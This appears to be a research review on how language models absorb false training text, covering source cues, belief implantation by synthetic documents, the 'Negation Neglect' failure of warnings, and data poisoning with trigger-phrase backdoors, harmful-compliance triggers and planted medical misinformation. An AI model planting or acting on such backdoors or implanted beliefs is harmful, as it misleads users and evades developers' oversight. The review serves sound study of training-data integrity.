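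The kind of check made a large difference. The smallest models favoured the correct answer in 96% of pairs when the check reversed an arithmetic calculation, and in 88% when it substituted a solution back into a linear equation. They did so in only 35% when the check compared a tangent line with a nearby point on the curve. That check is approximate even when the solution is correct, so a false rule is harder to tell from an ordinary approximation error.

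This result is encouraging for the optimistic view, but it may have a similar flaw to the random-error results. A model that can't calculate the remainder has to spread its probability over many possible remainders, which lowers the probability of any particular false solution. Krestnikov has not measured the aggregate share for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the 70.9% comes from this spreading.

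The truth's advantage also fell as the models grew, to 64.2% at 12 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million. An early version of the paper suggested that larger models might learn the false rule more readily than they learn from the checks. The current version offers no interpretation of the trend, because the gap between pair accuracy and the aggregate share shrinks with model size anyway.

### From mathematics to Wikipedia

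Krestnikov also altered names, dates and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In the random version, he replaced each one with another of the same type, so a paragraph about French history might mention a Japanese city. In the coherent version, he applied the same substitutions everywhere, so France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. He trained the models on equal amounts of original and altered text.

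The original paragraph won about 70% to 71% of pairs against random substitutions, and 46% to 49% against coherent ones. A frequency-matching model would win far more of the random pairs, nearly 100%, because so many random substitutions are possible. Earlier versions presented these figures as the mathematical result appearing again in natural language. The current version reports the random figures without drawing a conclusion from them.

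The aggregate share didn't show whether training favours the correct answer. Krestnikov calculated it on paragraphs with a single name to replace, for which he could list all the alternatives, about 2,764 on average. He first tested models trained only on unaltered Wikipedia, which should have scored close to 100%. They scored between 1.7% and 5.6%, because the small probabilities of thousands of false names added up to far more than the probability of the correct one. The measure is therefore useless for random substitutions in models of this size. For coherent substitutions, where each name has one alternative, the correct name's share was about 52%. That is consistent with frequency matching, although only 25 paragraphs had original and substituted names of equal length.

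He also mixed contradictory mathematical problems into educational web text and trained a 490-million-parameter model on it. This setup resembles ordinary pretraining, but he reports only pair accuracy and labels the figures descriptive. So the evidence that training favours correct answers more than their frequency would explain comes entirely from formal mathematics.

### How far the result extends

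In other studies of arithmetic, random errors also did little harm. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a model trained on worked additions with random intermediate steps needed more examples but still reached full accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024), models fine-tuned on noisy worked solutions kept perfect accuracy until the noise was heavy and affected every example.

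*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) comes closest to comparing random errors with systematic ones. Its models learned to add numbers of up to ten digits, then trained on their own answers to longer additions. They tolerated random wrong answers in up to 80% of the 19-digit additions in the final training data. Models trained on their own answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. A model's own mistakes tend to be systematic, so this result fits the view that systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

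All three studies support the averaging argument, but they can't confirm a preference like the 59% because they scored the answers that models produced and didn't calculate how much probability remained on errors. The 59% figure rests on one author's code and corpora. Krestnikov has released both, along with the results of individual runs, but nobody outside the project appears to have published a replication.

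His models are also tiny by current standards, and he makes no claim about production models. Mathematics suits the compression argument unusually well because a few rules generate an unlimited number of correct answers. No rule generates the name of Australia's capital, and as isolated facts "Canberra" and "Sydney" are equally arbitrary, so the true answer is no shorter to describe than the false one. Any advantage for Canberra would have to come from its links to other facts, and the experiments with observations and checks suggest that such links help only when the falsehood makes those other facts hard to predict.

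Real text also contains cues that these corpora leave out, such as its source and the way false statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel and colleagues found that even a one-layer model learned to separate true statements from false ones when its training text grouped them like this.

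## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Krestnikov's correct and wrong solutions all had the same format, but real documents, such as textbooks and forum threads, differ in vocabulary, layout and spelling. If they also differ in accuracy, a model can use the differences in style as source cues, which are features of a text that help predict how reliable it is.

### Why prediction rewards recognising the source

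Suppose 70% of the passages that answer some question are forum posts, half of them false, and 30% are textbook passages, 5% of them false. The false rate over all the passages is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 36.5%

If there is only one false answer, a model that can't tell forum text from textbook text does best by giving that answer a probability of 36.5% everywhere, for an expected loss of 0.656. A model that recognises the source can give the false answer 50% after forum text and 5% after textbook text, which lowers the expected loss to 0.545. So training rewards recognising the source, as it did with the encyclopedias and the travel forum, even though neither source here is always right.

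The text doesn't have to name its source, because its wording can indicate where it came from. Suppose a phrase is nine times as common in textbook passages as in forum posts. By Bayes' rule, a passage that contains it has a 79% chance of coming from a textbook, so its expected false rate is 14%.

Source cues matter most when the false answer is the more common one overall. If 80% of the forum posts gave the same false answer, 57.5% of all the passages would be false, and a model that ignored the source would give the false answer at low temperature. A model that used the source would still assign the true answer a probability of 95% after textbook-like text.

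In this example, the model only has to learn which answer to one question appears in textbooks. Trusting a source usually means relying on it about something new, which requires the model to learn that the source is right more generally. Its main evidence is whether the source's other statements agree with the rest of the training text. In the toy experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, the network memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones. That order makes sense, because a model can't use a page's errors as a cue until it has learned the facts that the page gets wrong.

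### Learning more from a reliable tag

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Some training examples were definitions consisting of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers about an alias, for example, what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them itself.

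The two main tags were random strings of six characters. In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers about the same alias, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if an unreliable definition equated abc with Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. The researchers then asked about these new aliases, and the model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag.

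In the second stage, the model came to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it was more likely to answer related questions as if a definition were true when that definition had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The first stage had changed how the model learned later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn without any algorithm designed for that purpose.

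The effect was small but clear over 20 runs with different tags and aliases. It became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers also reproduced it in other families of language models and in an image network. However, it appeared consistently only when the name came last in the definition.

When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider, but the model did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen before. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag rather than to trust the reliable one more. But the reliable tag did best when the researchers merged the two stages into one, and they say they are unsure why the results differ.

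They consider two mechanisms. One concerns the direction in which each training example moves the model's parameters. During the first stage, the researchers compared the direction for each second-stage definition with the direction for questions about the same alias. The two were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning one of these definitions also moves the model towards the right answers. Training on small batches may favour this similarity. The effect weakened as the batches grew, and it practically disappeared when a single batch held nearly all the data. But the model's accuracy also fell in general, so this doesn't settle the cause.

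Alternatively, the model may store definitions differently depending on their tag, and mostly retrieve the reliable ones when it answers. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations while it processed a question. With the standard word order, they couldn't recover which tag the alias's definition had, or even whether the alias had a definition. So the model probably doesn't look up the tag each time it answers, though it may still retrieve information only from where it stored the reliable definitions.

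### The preference for formal text

Few web pages carry a tag this consistent, but most have a recognisable style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects which of two conflicting claims a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two sets of facts, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. For each person, they put one set into five short biographies in one style and the other set into five in another style. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on all the biographies, then checked which version of each fact it assigned a higher probability when stated in a short, plain sentence. A model with no preference would favour each style's version 50% of the time.

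| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the first style's version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

These preferences are modest, and the one for correct spelling came mostly from dates and places of birth. But a match between the training text and the test sentences can't fully explain them. When Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size and was 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

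Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features mark text that agrees with the rest of their training data, and favour text with those features. To test this, they trained a model on biographies that each began with the name of a newspaper from one of two invented groups, A and B. For some people, extra passages in a neutral style supported A's facts either as often as B's or more often. For the rest, the model saw only two conflicting biographies, one from each group. When the extra passages supported both groups equally, the model favoured neither group's version of the people in this second set. As the passages supported A more often, the model increasingly favoured A's version. It did so even when every biography cited the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

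The same method changed the preference for newspaper style. Equal support for newspapers and novels erased it, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it.

So agreement with other text can create or undo a preference, but this doesn't prove that agreement produced the original preference for formal text. Formal writing might also be easier to learn from because it is more regular. Li and colleagues didn't pretrain a model to test this, and they warn that results from invented biographies may not carry over to real data.

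If a model trusts sources because they agree with the rest of its training text, source cues would have difficulty overcoming popular myths. A source that contradicts a myth disagrees with most of the text on that subject, so it would seem less reliable there. The model would have to learn to trust it from the source's text on other subjects, where most of the training text is right.

### Truthful personas

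A model could apply what it learns about reliability on one subject to another if reliable sources have something in common. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models group sources into personas, clusters that share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. On this hypothesis, a model infers from the prompt whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is more likely to be writing, and continues the text as that persona would.

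They looked for evidence in Alpaca, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A probe applied to Alpaca's activations after the question, but before any answer, predicted somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Its best F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%.

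They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. Human graders judged 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the figure to 7%. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

Part of the gain may still come from the test's design. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve by learning to answer "no". On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%.

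A controlled experiment gives better evidence about what the training text must contain. Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations written by simulated agents. Each equation began with its agent's name, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. When a new agent was truthful about three operators, the model predicted that the agent would also be truthful about a fourth.

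In the other version, each established agent was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap between agents. The training data still included the true meaning of every operator, but no group of agents was right about every operator. The model now predicted that the most truthful new agent would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the established agent with the most similar record was wrong about it.

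So this kind of trust requires sources that are reliable on many subjects and recognisable as a group. Encyclopedias and science reporting may come close. But if the engineers on a forum are excellent on bridges and too ready to believe claims about nutrition, a model that generalised from their posts on bridges would also accept their diet advice.

Joshi and colleagues also trained probes to read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations before it gave one. The probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever agent was writing. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation far less often. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the agent. If larger models do the same, a model that repeats a myth may also contain the correct answer, and a different cue could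 make the model give it.

### Naming the source in the training text

Developers can also name the source. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, one eighth of them useful and the rest junk. Each useful fact appeared 100 times, while the junk described so many people that most never appeared in training. The junk reduced the number of useful facts a model could store for its size by a factor of 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token before every useful biography, the junk reduced it only by a factor of two. They compare this token to Wikipedia's domain name placed at the start of each of its paragraphs, and conclude that a model can learn on its own which domains are rich in knowledge.

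The junk, though, consisted of facts about other people that hardly ever came up again, not falsehoods, so the models learned to favour text whose facts recurred. A model that does this would also favour a conspiracy website that makes the same claims on every page. Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, didn't harm learning of the useful facts, but they didn't test false versions of those facts.

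Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training on more text raised it to 37.8%, and so did selecting pages with a quality classifier. There was only one training run of each kind, so these results don't show that naming sources improves truthfulness more than the other two methods do.

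Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well. The model could still have learned which sites are reliable from the pages that followed each string. But short topic labels, such as "gaming forum", worked almost as well, and pages on the same topic can vary widely in accuracy. Gao and colleagues think the model may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or may have organised the text better without learning anything about quality.

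Later studies agree that web addresses help but differ on why. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with full addresses on 60 billion tokens matched models trained without them on 100 billion. Adding scores for educational quality or labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that both the domain and the rest of the address contribute to the gain. The domain usually reflects a page's format and quality, while the rest usually reflects its topic. Neither result shows whether models can tell accurate sites from merely well-written ones.

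Naming sources in training can also make a model dependent on the names. When Gao and colleagues trained a model with domain names on all of its text and tested it without them, it averaged 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without domain names. Leaving the names out of the final 10% of training fixed this. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related problem in models trained on artificial languages. Those trained with source information were worse at identifying the kind of text a short prompt came from. They caught up on longer prompts, but a bare question from a user is usually short.

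### When a false text looks like a good source

Much of this evidence concerns style or agreement rather than truth. Li and colleagues invented all the biographies in their experiments, so the newspaper version was no more likely to be true than the novel version, yet the model favoured it. It would presumably also favour a false claim written like a newspaper report over a true one in a chatty post.

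A trusted tag can outweigh direct evidence. In one version of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. The researchers warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain credibility in a similar way if enough text seems to support them.

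Users can also exploit cues by putting them in prompts. Gao and colleagues' model, trained with domain names, answered 53.6% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 60.9% when it began with a trivia website's address. A made-up address for a quiz site also improved its answers, so an address can help just by sounding reliable.

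Models also misuse explicit information about sources in their prompts. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently chose the trustworthy source when two sources in its prompt disagreed, and in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards the advice of a predictor described as 0% reliable. A model that makes such an error may have misjudged the source, or it may have judged the source correctly but not used that judgement. A benchmark described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) measures these two failures separately.

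None of these experiments trained a model on false documents made to imitate a reliable publisher, but the opening example suggests the likely effect. Suppose someone adds ten false passages in perfect textbook style for every 100 passages already in the corpus. The number of textbook-like passages rises from 30 to 40, and the number of false ones among them rises from 1.5 to 11.5, so the share that is false goes from 5% to 29%. A model that matches these frequencies would then give the false answer more often, even when continuing a real textbook.

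The model could avoid this if the imitations differed from real textbooks in a way it could detect. The experiment with volume numbers suggests that even an inconspicuous difference can be enough if it goes with disagreement elsewhere in the text. An imitator who made false statements about only one subject would be much harder to detect, because nearly all of their statements would agree with the rest of the corpus.

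## What happens when false text is labelled as false?

In fine-tuning experiments, models learned falsehoods labelled as false almost as readily as unlabelled ones. This is unexpected, because a model that can learn to distrust a newspaper by its volume numbers should also be able to use an explicit warning that a text is false. The result suggests that developers who keep false documents in the training text can't rely on labels alone to stop a model from learning the falsehoods.

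### Implanting a false belief

The experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model believes such a claim after this training, where believing means behaving as if the claim were true. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time. For each fact, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

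One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether models would use this fact without being asked about it by giving them related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models mostly relied on the false facts. They usually did so even when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, or when a second model argued against the facts over four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference.

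Probes gave a similar result. Those that Slocum and colleagues trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, still identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones.

The method worked less well on what the researchers call egregious facts, which contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

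Slocum and colleagues then added a disclaimer to the top of every document, saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the rest. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised them as false, so it had understood the disclaimers.

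The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference either. Belief was about the same whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none, although replacing technical language with everyday language lowered it somewhat. Li and colleagues found a preference for newspaper style, which seems to conflict with this result, but their model had to choose between two versions of each fact. The documents here all agreed, so there was less need to weigh one source against another.

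### Negation Neglect

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated documents that presented it as true, then opened and closed each document with several sentences warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. In a more extreme version, they also put reminders immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

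They fine-tuned a separate model on each claim and measured its belief rate with 50 questions of four types. Some questions were open-ended, some had a gap to fill in, and robustness questions tested whether the model was merely repeating the claim. The main model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 397 billion parameters.

| What the model was given | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claims | 2.5% |
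| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |

The warnings reduced the 90-point rise in belief by less than four points, and the repeated reminders worked no better. Yet the same model mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. The researchers call this failure Negation Neglect and found it in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

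Adding the correct version of events helped more. When the documents also stated that Noah Lyles had won the race, or gave the equivalent correction for the other claims, the average belief rate fell to 39.9%. Belief remained highest for the more plausible claims.

Denying the claim within the sentence worked best. The researchers wrote new documents for two of the claims that treated each as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The belief rate was 0% for the Sheeran claim and 7% for the claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, worked as a dentist. The model denied the dentist claim in open-ended answers but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a gap, probably because the word appeared near his name so often in the documents. When the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the training loss, the rate fell to 1.6%.

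The difference makes sense because the loss measures how well the model predicts the text. In a document with a separate warning, the model still has to predict a sentence in which Sheeran wins. When the denial is in the sentence itself, the model has to predict that he did not win, so it learns to deny the claim as it learns to predict the text. By the same logic, a fact-checking page that repeats a myth in full under the heading "False" may teach a model the myth, while a page that states that Sydney is not the capital of Australia probably won't teach it that Sydney is the capital.

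Other labels failed too. Mayne and colleagues tested four, including one that called the claim fictional and one that gave it a 3% probability of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, belief in the claim rose from 12% to above 97% with each label.

The problem can extend from facts to behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each preceded by a warning not to respond this way. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, picked up the bad behaviour about as often as when it was trained without the warnings. Not every model did, so this result is less general than the one for facts.

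### Why the warning fails to limit the belief

A model can predict the labelled documents well in at least two ways. It can treat Sheeran's victory as true everywhere, or it can predict mentions of the victory only in documents with a warning. Mayne and colleagues argue that models have an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true, meaning that training tends to find the first solution even though the second would fit the documents just as well.

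They tested this with a claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained a model on documents full of reminders that the claim was false, along with answers to 150 questions about Vesuvius. The model had written these answers before the training, so they either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. Adding them kept the model from adopting the claim in conversation. Its loss on unseen documents of the same kind still fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the added answers, so rejecting the claim didn't make the model worse at predicting them.

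In the second phase, the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents. The model's belief in the eruption then rose quickly. The model could represent the claim as false, but it didn't keep doing so without the extra answers. The researchers call their explanation partial because they haven't established where the bias comes from.

### Repeating a falsehood without believing it

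Some kinds of context do stop a model from absorbing a claim. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false story was true. The model no longer showed the belief when they tested it without the instruction. They suggest that training changed how the model role-plays but not how it normally answers. The same instruction was less effective at preventing the belief when it was placed at the top of a document.

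Mayne and colleagues report a similar result from a short experiment that they left out of their paper. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to reply with a full document asserting the claim. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all. Perhaps it could predict the document by copying from the prompt, so it had little need to store the claim. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer also summarised the false story and did little to prevent belief.

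Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe any claim placed in a special tag. They trained it on documents about many claims, with each document preceded by a tag containing its claim. The result depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. At the lowest of three rates, the model acted on a false claim only when the tag was present. At the two higher rates, it also believed the claim without the tag. How well a model limits a belief to its context can therefore depend on training settings as well as wording. But the tag supplied the claim instead of warning against it, so this doesn't show that a lower rate would fix Negation Neglect.

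Training a model to give answers that contradict what it has learned may also have side effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong but otherwise harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They then tested the models for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on the mildest errors in mathematics and more than 60% after training on the most extreme errors. The fine-tuned models stated wrong answers but still gave the true ones higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

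A second experiment, on 12 individual facts, is more informative because extremely wrong answers differ from mild ones in more than how strongly a model disbelieves them. The researchers produced two sets of false answers for each fact. For the first set, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning on the answers. The second set produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and generally left the model believing the falsehood more deeply. Content filters flagged almost none of the answers in either set.

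These results imply a trade-off in keeping false text in training. A model that accepts a false story may behave well otherwise but will be wrong about the story, while a model that learns to repeat a falsehood it rejects may retain the correct fact but behave worse elsewhere. This trade-off is so far only a possibility for labelled documents, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on questions and answers and did not test synthetic documents. They also used only LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

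### Would the same thing happen in pretraining?

The main objection to Negation Neglect is that models correctly treat Harry Potter as fictional. Pretraining text contains a great deal of fiction, and if models learned all of it as fact, they would constantly confuse novels with history. Readers of the paper raised this in an online discussion with its authors and suggested that the effect might be specific to narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly all the training text concerns one subject.

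The loss gives some support to this objection. Suppose a pretraining corpus has 50 passages that name Sheeran as the winner of the race and carry a warning, and 50 ordinary passages that name Lyles. Using the warnings to tell the two kinds apart lowers the loss, just as telling encyclopedias from the travel forum did for Australia's capital. But if the model is fine-tuned only on the 50 passages with warnings, it can name Sheeran everywhere and still have a loss close to zero, so learning to use the warnings would barely lower the loss further.

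Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out in *narrow finetuning is different* that most of a model's behaviour falls outside a narrow training set, so the loss doesn't constrain it. Narrow training also leaves unusual marks on a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text can reveal the general content of its fine-tuning data. Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary fine-tuning on a single false fact damaged a model's existing ability to tell real entities from invented ones.

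A co-author of *Negation Neglect* replied that Harry Potter is a poor test, because many documents describe the stories as books and films. Those documents could teach a model that Hogwarts is fictional even if it ignored every label on the stories themselves. The co-author added that training after pretraining might also matter.

The same reply mentioned an unpublished experiment in which half of the documents supported a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence. For the more egregious claims, the belief rate ended near 0%. This result is informal, because the author gave the figure from memory, but it suggests that other documents can keep a model from believing a false one, at least when the claim also contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. However, denials within the sentence had already worked on their own, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on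 a mixed corpus would learn to use separate warnings.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with unreliable tags showed that models can learn what a label means in some settings. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few documents with warnings like theirs to learn how to treat them. They tried to teach this in a small experiment that combined labelled documents about many claims with other documents that described the claims as false, but the results were mixed or negative.

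Retracted scientific papers are a natural test, since publishers often leave the text online under a retraction notice. In rough early trials, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but said the paper was retracted when asked about the paper itself. This looks like Negation Neglect in ordinary pretraining. But the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction, so the trials can't show that the model learned the conclusions from text labelled as retracted.

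A controlled pretraining experiment could settle the question. Researchers would invent several hundred claims about people and places that appear nowhere else, and scatter documents about them throughout an ordinary corpus. They would randomly assign each claim to appear with no warning, with a separate warning, or with a denial in the same sentence. For half of the claims in each group, they would also add ordinary documents giving the true version. This would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of other documents, which complicate the Harry Potter example. The researchers would also include another set of labelled claims, each with documents explaining that it was false, so that the model could learn what the warnings mean.

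The most informative claims would be those that carry a warning but that no other document contradicts. If the finished model treated them as true about as often as the claims without a warning, Negation Neglect would extend to pretraining, and labelling false text couldn't replace removing or rewriting it. If it treated them as true about as rarely as invented claims it had never seen, the failure would come from narrow fine-tuning.

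## How much false text does it take to change a model's answers?

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant each false claim, and those documents made up half of the fine-tuning data. In a pretraining corpus of a billion documents, the same 40,000 would be 0.004%. They could still change the model's answers if the effect depends on the number of false documents rather than their share of the training data.

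If a model matches frequencies, its answer to a question depends on the share of false text among the passages that answer that question, not on the share in the whole corpus. Suppose 40 documents correctly name the founder of a small town and 10 name someone else. The false share for that question is 20%, whether the corpus has a million documents or a billion. If the corpus grows so that 80 documents are correct and still only 10 are false, the false share falls to 11%. If no document names the real founder, the 10 false ones make the false share 100%, however large the corpus is.

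Whether false documents change a model's answers should depend on their absolute number when nothing else in the corpus contradicts them, and on their share when the amount of true text grows with the corpus. In either case, the model needs to see the false claim often enough to learn it.

### The same 250 documents in every model

Most research on this question concerns data poisoning, in which someone places false or harmful text in training data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew roughly in proportion to model size. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

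With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, a share more than 20 times smaller, but the attack worked equally well on both.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

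These experiments did not implant a false belief. The trigger phrase presumably appeared almost nowhere else in the training data, so nearly all the text that followed it was poisoned, however much clean text the researchers added. But every page that names Canberra as Australia's capital would work against a false claim that the capital is Sydney. The result therefore doesn't mean that 250 web pages could make a large model answer "Sydney".

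Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. They did not test whether their pretraining attacks would survive the later stages of training.

### False text without a trigger

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University tested something closer to ordinary misinformation by putting false medical text into The Pile, a large public training dataset. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields with misinformation. Models trained on the altered data gave more false answers about the chosen topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects.

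When the researchers reduced misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the answers still contained false information. Models trained on unaltered text also make medical mistakes, so the increase over those models is more informative than the total. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%.

The 0.001% figure is a share of all the training data, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. Each of the 60 topics appeared in about 0.075% of the documents on average, so if all the misinformation had concerned one such topic, it would have made up about 1.3% of the text on that topic. Its share of the text on a particular question could be much higher. Accurate articles about a drug rarely deny side effects that nobody has proposed, so there may be almost no text contradicting an article that invents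 one.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the articles' share of the corpus must stay the same as the corpus grows. If 250 documents were enough, as in the trigger experiments, the estimate would be 160 times too high. But the trigger result may not apply to a false medical claim, because the corpus contains at least some true text that contradicts it.

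*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the share of poisoned text does matter when there is competing text. The researchers tried to make models prefer one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, without using a trigger. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens came from passages favouring one company. They then compared the probability the models gave to new passages favouring that company with the probability they gave to the same passages with the names swapped. The models' preferences shifted clearly towards the favoured company.

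Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at any given share of poisoned text, the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The effect was roughly the same at every size, though it should have been stronger in larger models if only the number of poisoned tokens mattered. This makes sense if ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus also grows with the corpus and dilutes the poison. But the effect was most consistent across sizes at the higher shares, where it may already have been near its maximum.

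Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Larger models may therefore lose more of a planted preference in later training. However, a preference between companies differs from a factual belief, and even the largest of these models was small.

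### Facts that few documents mention

If true text protects a model from false text, facts that few documents mention should be the easiest to corrupt. Models also learn these facts less well. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), among others, linked a model's knowledge of a fact to how often its subject and answer appear together in the training documents. They also retrained a model after removing the documents that paired subject and answer for a set of questions, which made up 30% of the data. Removing that much text changes the corpus in many other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of losing those particular documents.

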